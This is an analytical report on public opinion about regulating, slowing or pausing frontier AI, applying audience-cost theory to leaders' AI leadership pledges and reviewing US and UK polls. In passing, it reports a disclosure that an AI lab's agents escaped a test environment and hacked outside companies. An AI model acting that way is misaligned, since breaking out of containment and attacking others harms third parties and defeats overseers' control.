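# Public support for AI regulation and slowdown: would voters punish or reward leaders who hold back?

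## Audience costs, and what it would mean for them to run in reverse

An audience cost is the domestic political penalty a leader faces for breaking a public commitment. The political scientist James Fearon set out the idea in 1994 to explain how a government's threat of war can be credible even though everyone knows that governments bluff. A leader who threatens in public and then backs down has to face voters afterwards, so an opponent who knows this has some reason to take the threat seriously. Scholars of international relations have since applied the idea to trade agreements, climate targets and other promises.

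A leadership pledge is a government's public promise that its country will lead, dominate or stay at the front in AI. Restraint is any government choice to limit, slow or pause the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), alone or by agreement with other countries. A government that makes a leadership pledge and then chooses restraint appears to have broken its word, and Fearon's argument suggests that voters will punish it. But voters who never wanted an AI race might be glad to see their leader leave it. This would be a reverse audience cost, in which the leader gains more support by abandoning the commitment than by carrying it out.

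According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters about discussions with White House officials on the need to slow down. The petition's signatories argued that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone, which leaves the decision to governments. The White House has leaned against a slowdown, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of its September accord with the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

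### How a public threat binds a leader

Two states disputing territory would each rather settle than fight, but each wants the better share of the settlement and so has a reason to overstate its readiness for war. Fearon addressed this problem by examining what a leader loses by backing down. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011), a long critique of the theory, sets out his reasoning before attacking it. A leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute was about, and that loss is the same whenever the leader retreats. As the crisis goes on, it adds physical expense, the risk of accidental war, and the damage to a leader's standing with onlookers from retreating after public demands or a show of force. Only this damage to the leader's standing is the audience cost. Public anger over the lost territory doesn't count, since voters would have been just as angry if the leader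 had conceded quietly.

In Fearon's account, audience costs make a public threat informative, because a leader unwilling to fight would hesitate to risk them. They can also change what the leader wants to do, since someone who would have conceded before making the threat may prefer to fight after making it. Thomas Schelling had earlier compared the tactic to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. If one side visibly commits itself, the other gives in, but if both commit before either notices, they go to war, possibly over stakes that neither at first thought worth a war. Fearon concluded that democracies, whose leaders answer to voters, should make fewer half-hearted challenges and prevail more often in crises.

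It is less obvious why voters should care about consistency. Fearon thought that a retreat gives opposition politicians a chance to accuse the leader of damaging the country's credibility or honour. Later writers added that a country with a reputation for honesty does better in its next negotiation, and that an empty threat reveals a leader's incompetence. The arguments from credibility and honesty assume that a foreign government took the leader's word seriously, but the argument from incompetence does not, so it applies more easily to promises that a leader makes mainly to people at home.

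Fearon returned to the subject during the Syrian crisis of 2013, when President Obama had drawn a "red line" over chemical weapons. In *"Credibility" is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013), on the blog The Monkey Cage, he discussed two pieces of advice that commentators often gave presidents together: never draw a line you will not enforce, and never use force merely to protect your credibility. The second makes the first pointless, because if leaders always do whatever suits them at the moment of decision, nobody can learn anything from their earlier statements. A commitment conveys information only because breaking it hurts the leader who made it, and avoiding that harm will sometimes push a leader into a policy that looks unwise on its merits.

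### From threats to promises

Snyder and Borghard consider only threats that leaders make during a crisis, and they note that audience cost theory has generally treated threats and promises differently. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, argue that if voters object to inconsistency as such, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then goes in. Their historical example is Abraham Lincoln, who declared in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states and within months was planning an attack in Virginia. In their survey experiment, people penalised both kinds of reversal, but they penalised the president less for breaking a promise to stay out. One reason they suggest, which matters for AI, is that a promise to stay out has no stated conditions, so people may hear it as "at this time", whereas a threat specifies the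 act that will trigger it, so anyone can see when the leader has failed to respond.

Climate targets are more like a leadership pledge, because governments choose them for themselves and no court enforces them. Casler, Clark and Zucker argue in *Do Pledges Bind* (2024) that voters can enforce them instead. Under the Paris Agreement each country announces its own target; in 2021 the United States pledged to cut net emissions to 50 to 52 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Outside monitors track progress and journalists report whether a country is on course, so even a voter who knows nothing about energy policy can tell whether a leader is meeting the target. Tingley (2019) reports survey experiments in which even voluntary commitments raised public support for emissions controls. This complicates matters a little, because it means a pledge can change what people want as well as what they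 expect.

*Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012), a study of trade policy, raises the difficulty that matters most for AI. It splits the public's reaction into a consistency effect (dislike of a leader who breaks past promises) and a policy effect (dislike of the policy itself). A worker whose job depends on a tariff is unlikely to welcome its removal just because a treaty requires it. Chaudoin gives a starker case from Kenya, which joined the International Criminal Court in 2005. When the court moved against six Kenyan politicians over the violence after the 2007 election, support for the proceedings was high in some regions and much lower in others, even though Kenya's promise to the court was the same everywhere. The difference depended largely on how people felt about the accused.

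### The pledge to lead in AI

The US government has openly and repeatedly pledged to lead the world in AI. Its web page for the *AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" and promises that under President Trump "our Nation will win". The plan itself, published in July 2025, calls it imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Fourteen months later, "Lead the World in AI" still came first under "Top Priorities" in the website menu above the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on what the administration now calls "Super Intelligence".

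These statements have some of what Fearon's argument requires. They are public and official, the government has repeated them, and an opposition politician could easily quote "unquestioned and unchallenged" at a president who agreed to a pause. In other respects, they fit his argument only loosely.

The main difficulty in applying audience costs to the Action Plan's pledge to lead in AI is that the pledge is vague. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that presidents lose less by failing to carry out a vague threat than a specific one. The Action Plan's language is dramatic but not specific. No agreed measure shows when a country has stopped leading in AI, and the plan's web page refers to having the largest "AI ecosystem", which a country could presumably keep while limiting the training of its few most powerful models. Leading is also relative.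 If China slowed down under the same agreement, an American president could plausibly say that the United States was still ahead. Slowing down under an agreement would therefore break the pledge less clearly than slowing down unilaterally.

A leadership pledge also differs from a threat. The leader has not told a foreign government "if you do this, we will do that", so there is no single act of defiance for newspapers to report as a humiliation. The pledge also has no deadline. A threat in a crisis falls due within days and the American climate target falls due in 2030, but a promise to lead can run on indefinitely without anyone being able to demand that it be fulfilled by a given date.

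All this makes it easier for a leader to justify holding back. Snyder and Borghard list excuses that governments have used to escape from threats: the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, a concession elsewhere made action unnecessary, a lesser step had already fulfilled the threat, or circumstances had changed. Most of these have an obvious counterpart in AI. A president could point to new data centres as proof of leadership, or cite an event such as OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. Levy and colleagues even found that a president who dropped a threat after citing new information did better than one who had never made it. The looseness of the pledge probably reduces the penalty for breaking it, but it may also shrink any reward, because voters who favour restraint cannot easily tell when a leader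 has delivered it.

### When breaking a promise pays

A leader can suffer an audience cost and benefit from a reverse audience cost from the same decision, because the two terms rest on different comparisons. The figures below are invented approval ratings, in percent, for a country whose public prefers restraint.

| | Leader presses ahead | Leader chooses restraint |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge made | 40 | 55 |
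| Pledge to lead made | 38 | 45 |

The top row shows the policy gap. When the leader has made no pledge, public approval is 15 points higher for restraint than for pressing ahead. The left-hand column shows that the pledge itself lowered approval by 2 points. The equivalent in the literature on threats is a belligerence cost, the approval a leader loses by making a threat in the first place. In the right-hand column, approval is 10 points lower for the leader who pledged and then held back than for the one who held back without pledging. Subtracting the 2 points for the pledge leaves an inconsistency penalty of 8 points, which is the approval lost by saying one thing and doing another.

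Now compare the two cells of the bottom row. Having made the pledge, the leader gets 38 percent by keeping it and 45 percent by breaking it. The gain of 7 points is the policy gap minus the inconsistency penalty:

gain from breaking the pledge = policy gap − inconsistency penalty

The approval a leader loses by making the pledge drops out of the comparison, because the leader loses it whether or not the pledge is kept. (If voters also gave a leader credit for keeping a promise they disliked, that credit would reduce the gain from breaking it.) A reverse audience cost exists whenever the policy gap is larger than the penalty for breaking the promise, so it can exist even when voters dislike broken promises.

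Fearon and the critics disagree partly because they compare different cells. Snyder and Borghard ask whether a leader who made an empty threat would have stood higher by carrying it out, which is a question about the bottom row. They searched the crises since 1945 for a public that opposed using force but still punished its leader for not following through, and found none. Fearon replied in 2013 that public support for backing down does not show that there was no audience cost. His test is whether the leader would have done better never to have made the threat, which is a question about the right-hand column. Both can be correct, because a president might regret promising to dominate AI and still gain by dropping the promise. The bottom row matters more to a president deciding what to do next, since the pledge has already been made.

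Average disapproval can hide voters' different reasons for disapproving. Chaudoin contrasts a hawk, who disapproves of an empty threat because the leader did not fight, with a dove, who disapproves because the leader threatened at all. Voters on AI may divide in a similar way, and a leader will care most about those whose support they could win. In a dissertation on domestic politics and international bargaining, Park drops the assumption that citizens always punish a broken commitment and makes punishment depend on, among other things, what they gain from the outcome and how complex the issue is. AI policy is complex, which is a reason to doubt that the penalty for inconsistency is fixed.

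### Four questions that need separate answers

The claim that voters would reward restraint assumes four things: that people favour restraint, that they would forgive the broken pledge, that it would change their vote, and that leaders answer to voters at all. Showing that one of these is true does not settle the others.

Opinion polls can indicate whether people favour restraint, but the results depend heavily on what alternative the question offers. Respondents can agree that AI should develop more slowly without giving anything up. A forced-choice question, which makes people pick between two goals such as stricter rules and staying ahead of China, is closer to the choice a leader faces. So is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, allowing researchers to measure each feature's effect. But unless the wording mentions an earlier promise,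 both methods measure only the policy gap.

Testing whether voters forgive a broken pledge requires experiments that tell only some people about the pledge, because in real politics nobody can observe the same president with and without it. The ideal design would fill all four cells of the table, but the best-known early experiments on threats filled two, comparing a president who threatened and backed down with one who stayed out from the start. Chaudoin points out that these presidents differ in policy as well as consistency, since one of them issued a threat, so either difference could explain the drop in approval.

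Whether any of this changes votes depends on salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. Casler and colleagues tested how climate pledges affect both approval and candidate choice. Republicans in their studies disapproved when a president missed the American target, but this did not affect which candidate they chose once they could see the candidates' other positions. The same could easily happen with AI. Experiments that ask people to choose between candidates help show whether it does. Real elections help too, though it is hard to separate the effect of AI from party loyalty, money and everything else on the ballot.

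Finally, leaders may not be listening mainly, or at all, to voters. Casler and colleagues cite work on international law that finds only weak and inconsistent links between what publics prefer and what governments do, and Snyder and Borghard observe that a leader on the way out of office may not mind being punished. The evidence has to come from what governments did when they could have chosen restraint, how earlier leaders fared after accepting limits on a weapon or a technology, and who was pressing them at the time. A selection effect distorts that record, because leaders avoid commitments they expect to be punished for breaking. Historians therefore seldom see the punishment, and its absence is only weak evidence that leaders would escape it. The governments that made leadership pledges presumably expected approval, though not necessarily from the median voter. Some scholars have applied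 the theory to authoritarian leaders who answer only to domestic elites. An elected president also has to satisfy party allies, investors and security officials, any of whom might punish a retreat that the public would welcome.

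## What US polls show about slowing AI, regulating it and staying ahead of China

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it more. Most also think it is at least somewhat important that the United States leads the world in AI. Pollsters usually ask about these views separately, so respondents don't have to choose between them. A few surveys have made them choose, and in all the main ones from 2025 and 2026, more people chose caution. The margin depends on the wording, and for questions about a pause it varies so much that no single figure can represent what the public wants.

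### Pace and rules

In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Respondents came from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by random sampling, which makes the result more trustworthy than one from volunteers who sign up for online surveys.

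Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports nearly the same result from an earlier survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February. In that survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow, and 16 percent were not sure. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked outside companies and the AI employees' petition both came between the two polls. Neither seems to have persuaded many more people that the pace is too fast. But Pew's respondents could answer "not sure" and AP-NORC's apparently could not, which might hide a shift of a few points.

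Other pollsters' figures vary more. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71 percent said AI development was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The lowest recent figure, about half, comes from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). The poll's sponsor is a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in New York and was a top target of the AI industry. Any influence the sponsor's views had on the result did not raise this figure.

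Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options for how AI companies in the United States should handle the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The other two options together drew at most 23 percent. Two weeks earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, more than half said slowing AI development would be good.

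The majorities for regulation are about as large. In October, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57 percent wanted more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans, also from October, in which 76 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults a similar question in February and March. In its *AI Topline* (2026), 65 percent said too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in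 early October, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new regulations and believed that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

These questions ask people to compare current rules with something stricter, and current rules are lenient. The White House's September accord with the industry relies largely on companies to police themselves, so a person who asks for "more" may have quite modest rules in mind. Support also drops when a question gives a reason for lighter regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which gave no such reason and used a word hardly anyone could object to, 91 percent called it very or somewhat important to establish "guardrails" for AI. A smaller majority favored strict rules in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t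 Want It in Charge* (2026), where 59 percent chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25 percent chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

The prospect of slower progress alone seems to put few people off regulation. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 percent were in favour and 9 percent against. Many respondents already thought AI was developing too fast, so they may have seen a slowdown as an advantage.

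Americans agree much less about who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters split between the tech industry itself (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent), and only 11 percent named the president (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). When Navigator let people pick three bodies they trusted, nearly half included independent experts outside government and industry, a third included a new federal agency, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This distrust weakens the case that voters would reward restraint, because a president might adopt a popular policy and get little credit from people who doubt that any politician will carry it out.

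The polls also don't show exactly what people want slowed. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in general. Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, and 6 in 10 registered voters thought things were moving too quickly. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he was worried about self-driving trucks on the interstate. When Quinnipiac asked which people feared more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns, safety and security came first at 44 percent, followed by the economy and the effect on society at 35 percent each. Limiting the training of new frontier models would directly address the fear of autonomous agents. It would do little about Theusch's worry, at least in the short run, because companies could keep putting existing systems into trucks.

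### Leading the world

The pledge to dominate AI also has public support, at least on the surface. In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it is for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. About 37 percent gave it a 10, 72 percent gave it 6 or more, and about 15 percent gave it less than 5. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72 percent again answered 6 or more. RAND concluded that the public and the White House saw the race in much the same way.

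Pew's results a year later look less favourable to the pledge than RAND's, mostly because the two organisations grouped the answers differently. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 43 percent called US leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. The first two groups add up to 77 percent, close to RAND's 72. In both surveys, about four in ten Americans care a great deal about leading (37 percent at the top of RAND's scale and 43 percent in Pew's survey), and most of the rest care mildly.

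In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. About half said so about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People could rate every goal as highly as they liked, so the lower score for competing with China wasn't the result of a forced choice between goals.

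Few Americans believe their country is ahead of China in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were about equal and a third were unsure. Even among Republicans and Republican leaners, 30 percent put China ahead and 17 percent the United States. These views could help or hurt a leader who holds back. Voters who think the race is already lost may see little point in hurrying, while others may be alarmed at anything that lets the gap grow. The argument that America can slow down under an agreement because it is still ahead is weaker, though, when many voters don't believe it is ahead.

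Many Americans want AI to slow down and also want the US to lead it. In Pew's two surveys, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 77 percent thought US leadership was at least somewhat important. Those shares add up to 140 percent, so at least 40 percent of adults held both views, unless opinion moved between February and June. A smaller group, 43 percent, cared strongly about leading, and the share of adults who felt that way and also thought AI was advancing too quickly could be anywhere from 6 to 43 percent. The published totals don't show how many people feel a serious conflict between the two views.

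One way to slow AI at home and still protect America's lead is to hold China back. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters wanted both to keep America's lead and to slow China's AI development. Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works, found this support among voters of both parties. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported one such policy, export controls to keep AI software and hardware from adversaries.

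People also differ in why they want the US to lead. RAND found that those more familiar with AI applications placed more value on US leadership, even after accounting for sex, education and age. Familiarity made no difference to how much people worried about China leading. Some people therefore probably want to stay ahead more because of China than because of AI, and they might accept a slower pace fairly readily if China had to accept it too.

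Others may be resigned to the pace of AI rather than torn about it. In a March 2026 survey from Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*, 66 percent said AI was developing too fast and 76 percent said people just need to keep up with it. Someone who dislikes the pace but thinks nobody can change it would agree with both statements. They might welcome a slowdown without ever having demanded one.

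### Making people choose

A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between caution and competition in developing AI. One Democratic and one Republican polling firm directed the survey, which interviewed 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. About 8 in 10 favoured developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the United States, and about 2 in 10 preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

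The result is lopsided partly because of the wording. "Careful" sounds good, and respondents could choose it while assuming that a careful America would stay ahead anyway. Balara's description of the question gives staying ahead as the reason to go fast, but doesn't mention that going carefully could mean falling behind. An earlier poll suggests that mentioning China made little difference. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77 percent said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23 percent favoured rapid advances. The Daily Beast describes a choice about mistakes and speed, with no foreign rival, yet the split was almost the same as the one Fox News found after naming China. The two polls differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that people responded mainly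 to "careful" and "get it right".

In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority chose stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially losing the lead to China. Of the surveys discussed here, this question comes closest to the decision that a president who had pledged to keep the US ahead in AI would face. The actual decision would be harder, because "potentially" lets respondents hope that the US won't lose its lead, and stricter rules are a milder form of restraint than a pause.

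Mentioning China may reduce Republican support for regulation. In March 2025, Change Research asked about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party group chose the rules. The April 2026 question instead gave China taking the lead as the risk, and Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The difference could be due to the year between the surveys or to the wording, since Republicans are likely to be more bothered by losing to China than by American companies losing business.

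The broadest survey, by the AI Policy Institute, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to compare three policies, two at a time. The first, mandatory standards, would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The second, no regulation, would leave users with all responsibility for illegal activity. The third, which the institute calls an outright ban, would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

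Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to the ban by 66 to 21. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17, so support for the ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards. The institute interprets the 63 percent more as a refusal to leave AI ungoverned than as a wish for prohibition, and this seems right. Its questions on local data centres show the same pattern with the wording of the ban held constant. 57 percent would ban a new data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38 percent if the alternative came with safeguards.

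Question format also mattered. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation. The highest figures in the survey came from statements that people could accept or reject. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements put to them, and these respondents did not have to give anything up to support the off switch.

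Some of the organisations that pay for such polls want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute describes its polling as independent research, but it advocates government action on AI risk. It also recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, which is a weaker method than AP-NORC's. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, published a survey of 2,000 adults (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' work AI threatens. In that poll, guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. Navigator is a progressive project that also advises on political messaging.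 These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and on general questions the polls mostly agree with AP-NORC, Pew and Fox News. Sponsors are more likely to influence results through the answers they offer respondents. Few people defend a system in which users bear all responsibility for illegal activity, so the 78 to 8 percent result partly measures how unattractive that option is.

### From regulation to prohibition

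These polls cover four different policies, although journalists and campaigners often cite them all as evidence that the public wants to slow AI down. Regulation puts conditions on developers while development continues. A slowdown reduces the pace without halting it. A pause halts some kind of development until a condition is met, usually proof of safety, and a prohibition halts it permanently. The AI Policy Institute's "outright ban" was explicitly temporary, so it counts as a pause here. The table gives the percentages for and against each policy. Where respondents had to choose between two options, support for the rival option counts as "against".

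| Policy | What respondents considered | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86 | 9 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Regulation | Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78 | 8 | AI Policy Institute |
| Regulation | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal to promote innovation | 59 | 25 | Rutgers University |
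| Slowdown | Careful development, or rapid to stay ahead of China | about 80 | about 20 | Balara |
| Slowdown | Slow down, as one of four options | 47 | n/a | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Pause | Stop powerful AI until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30 | n/a | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Pause | Nothing more powerful than today's AI until proven safe, or mandatory standards | 21 | 66 | AI Policy Institute |
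| Pause | Nothing more powerful than today's AI until proven safe, or no regulation | 63 | 17 | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82 | 8 | AI Policy Institute |
| Prohibition | No local data centre, or one with safeguards | 38 | 47 | AI Policy Institute |

A majority supports regulation under every wording. Support for a pause varies much more with the question. In one survey, on the same two days, support for something like a pause ranged from 21 to 82 percent. Part of that range reflects real differences between the proposals. "Smarter than humans" sounds further away than "more powerful than today's", so halting there seems to require giving up less now, though a person who thought that point was close would see little difference. The larger reason is whether people were offered an alternative. The 82 percent agreed with a statement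 presented on its own, while the 21 percent could also have chosen mandatory standards, which most people preferred.

The row on prohibition is about data centres, not AI models, and people object to data centres for separate reasons, including the environment. These surveys include almost nothing on a permanent ban on advanced AI. CBS News reported that people want to slow development but not stop it, and only a small share of respondents preferred even a temporary ban to standards, which suggests that only a minority would support a permanent one.

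Voters will compare a leader's policy of restraint with whatever the opposition proposes. A president who called for a pause might have the support of the 63 percent if the other party wanted no rules at all, but could be left with the 21 percent if it offered mandatory safety standards. Standards are the safer choice in both cases, although standards strict enough to delay a frontier model would be harder to tell apart from a pause. None of these poll questions describes rules in enough detail to show how strict they could be before support began to fall.

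It also matters whether one country slows down or all of them do. Quinnipiac asked about companies in the United States, so the 30 percent who wanted a stop were, taken literally, willing for American companies to stop whatever others did. The Fox News and Change Research questions also present China as a competitor that keeps going. None of the questions above compares a pause by the United States alone with one that China joins. Support ought to be higher for a joint pause, because an agreement would remove the main drawback of strict rules given in the Change Research question. An agreement would also, in principle, answer President Trump's stated objection that slowing down would give China an advantage.

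The increase may be smaller than that argument implies. In an AI Policy Institute survey, 55 percent favoured coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 percent opposed it, among the weakest results for any measure in the survey. Support among Republicans was 49 percent. When Navigator asked whom people trusted to regulate AI, 21 percent included an international organisation, the same share that included AI companies. Americans who would like China to slow down may still doubt that it would keep to an agreement, or dislike the kind of international body that would have to verify its compliance.

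Even the clearest of these results doesn't directly measure the policy gap between restraint and pressing ahead. Caution leads by about 60 points in the Fox News question, but respondents were choosing between approaches to AI, not judging a president who had chosen one. Presidential approval depends heavily on party. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and many of those people would disapprove of almost anything the president did. Even a popular change in AI policy might therefore move approval by only a few points.

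### Party and age

Democrats are more cautious about AI than Republicans, but majorities in both parties want it developed more slowly and regulated better. The size of the gap between the parties depends on the poll question.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have an off switch | 88 | 83 | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82 | 77 | AI Policy Institute |
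| Want more regulation of AI | 74 | 61 | Navigator Research |
| Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86 | 68 | University of Southern California |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | Labow |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34 | 54 | Pew Research Center |

Democrats and Republicans are closest on safeguards in the abstract. They are much further apart on whether the government has done enough, probably because answering that question means judging a Republican administration. In the Annenberg survey, 39 percent of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, against 14 percent of Democrats. These gaps are still small by current American standards. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Annenberg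 Public Policy Center that the lack of polarisation offers "real potential rewards to either party" if it can convince the public that its approach is correct.

The political rewards of restraint would differ by party. Among Republicans, 54 percent think AI is developing too fast and 54 percent attach great importance to leading the world in it. These figures come from different surveys, so they don't show whether the two groups are largely the same people. A Republican president who chose restraint would be acting on a worry shared by about half the party's voters, but risking a goal that about half value highly. A Democratic president would have fewer such voters to lose. Presenting restraint as a security measure might reduce the risk for a Republican. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of national-security testing for the most capable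 models (65 percent to 56) and of cybersecurity requirements for developers (71 percent to 65).

Younger Americans care least about US leadership in AI. In Pew's June survey, 26 percent of adults under 30 called it extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those aged 65 and over. Young adults have also become more negative about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47 percent of people aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. Among all adults, the share rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, returning to about its 2023 level. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about the pace of AI than people aged 60 or older, and in the December Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than average to want a careful approach.

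The AI Policy Institute found the opposite. In its survey, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73 percent of those 65 and older, and only half of the youngest group preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones. AP-NORC's and Gallup's results deserve more weight, because the institute surveyed perhaps 200 to 400 people in each age band, all from panels that people choose to join. The polls also asked different questions. Older people can worry more about AI than younger people do and still be less willing to see it slow down, because they are also more likely to want America to win.

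## Public opinion in the UK, Europe, China and other countries

A president who slowed American AI would risk a lead that many voters value. Most other countries have no such lead, but by holding back they might give up a chance to catch up or to rely less on American and Chinese companies. People in Britain and the European Union want AI regulated about as much as Americans do, and most also want their own companies to build it. People in parts of Asia are more hopeful about the technology. Chinese opinion has to be considered separately because China's leaders don't face competitive elections and its citizens have reasons to be careful about what they tell pollsters.

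### Britain

The UK Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but by December 2025 the government had still not proposed a bill. Keir Starmer also declared as prime minister in 2025 that "Britain will be one of the great AI superpowers", as reported in Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. A prime minister who limited frontier AI would arguably break the superpower pledge while keeping the manifesto promise. Voters could therefore also punish a British government for inconsistency if it fails to restrain AI companies.

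British and American opinion on the pace of AI is almost identical. *UK Compass* describes a December 2025 survey of 2,911 UK adults by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, for which YouGov collected the data. Of those surveyed, 65 percent said AI was developing too fast and 2 percent said too slowly. Stronger laws to make AI safe had the support of 85 percent, while 10 percent preferred voluntary industry guidelines.

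*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports the latest joint survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The survey took place in November 2024 and used a panel recruited by random sampling. Of those surveyed, 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. People who gave that answer may want more AI, provided that it comes with rules.

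Other pollsters have told respondents about the possible downsides of caution. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's own follow-up poll, and King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a survey by the polling firm Opinium. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) reports an older poll by Public First. ITIF is an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. The figures in the table are percentages.

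| When | People surveyed | What they considered | For caution | For speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,928 | No AI products until proof of safety, even if this slows things down | 89 | n/a | Parker |
| April 2026 | 2,000 | Close regulation of AI companies, even if it slows development and innovation | 66 | n/a | King's College London |
| 2024 | over 2,000 | Responsible development at the expense of speed, or moving fast to stay at the frontier | 43 | 39 | ITIF |
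| September 2025 | 1,928 | Keeping up with other countries, even if this means lighter rules | n/a | 38 | Parker |

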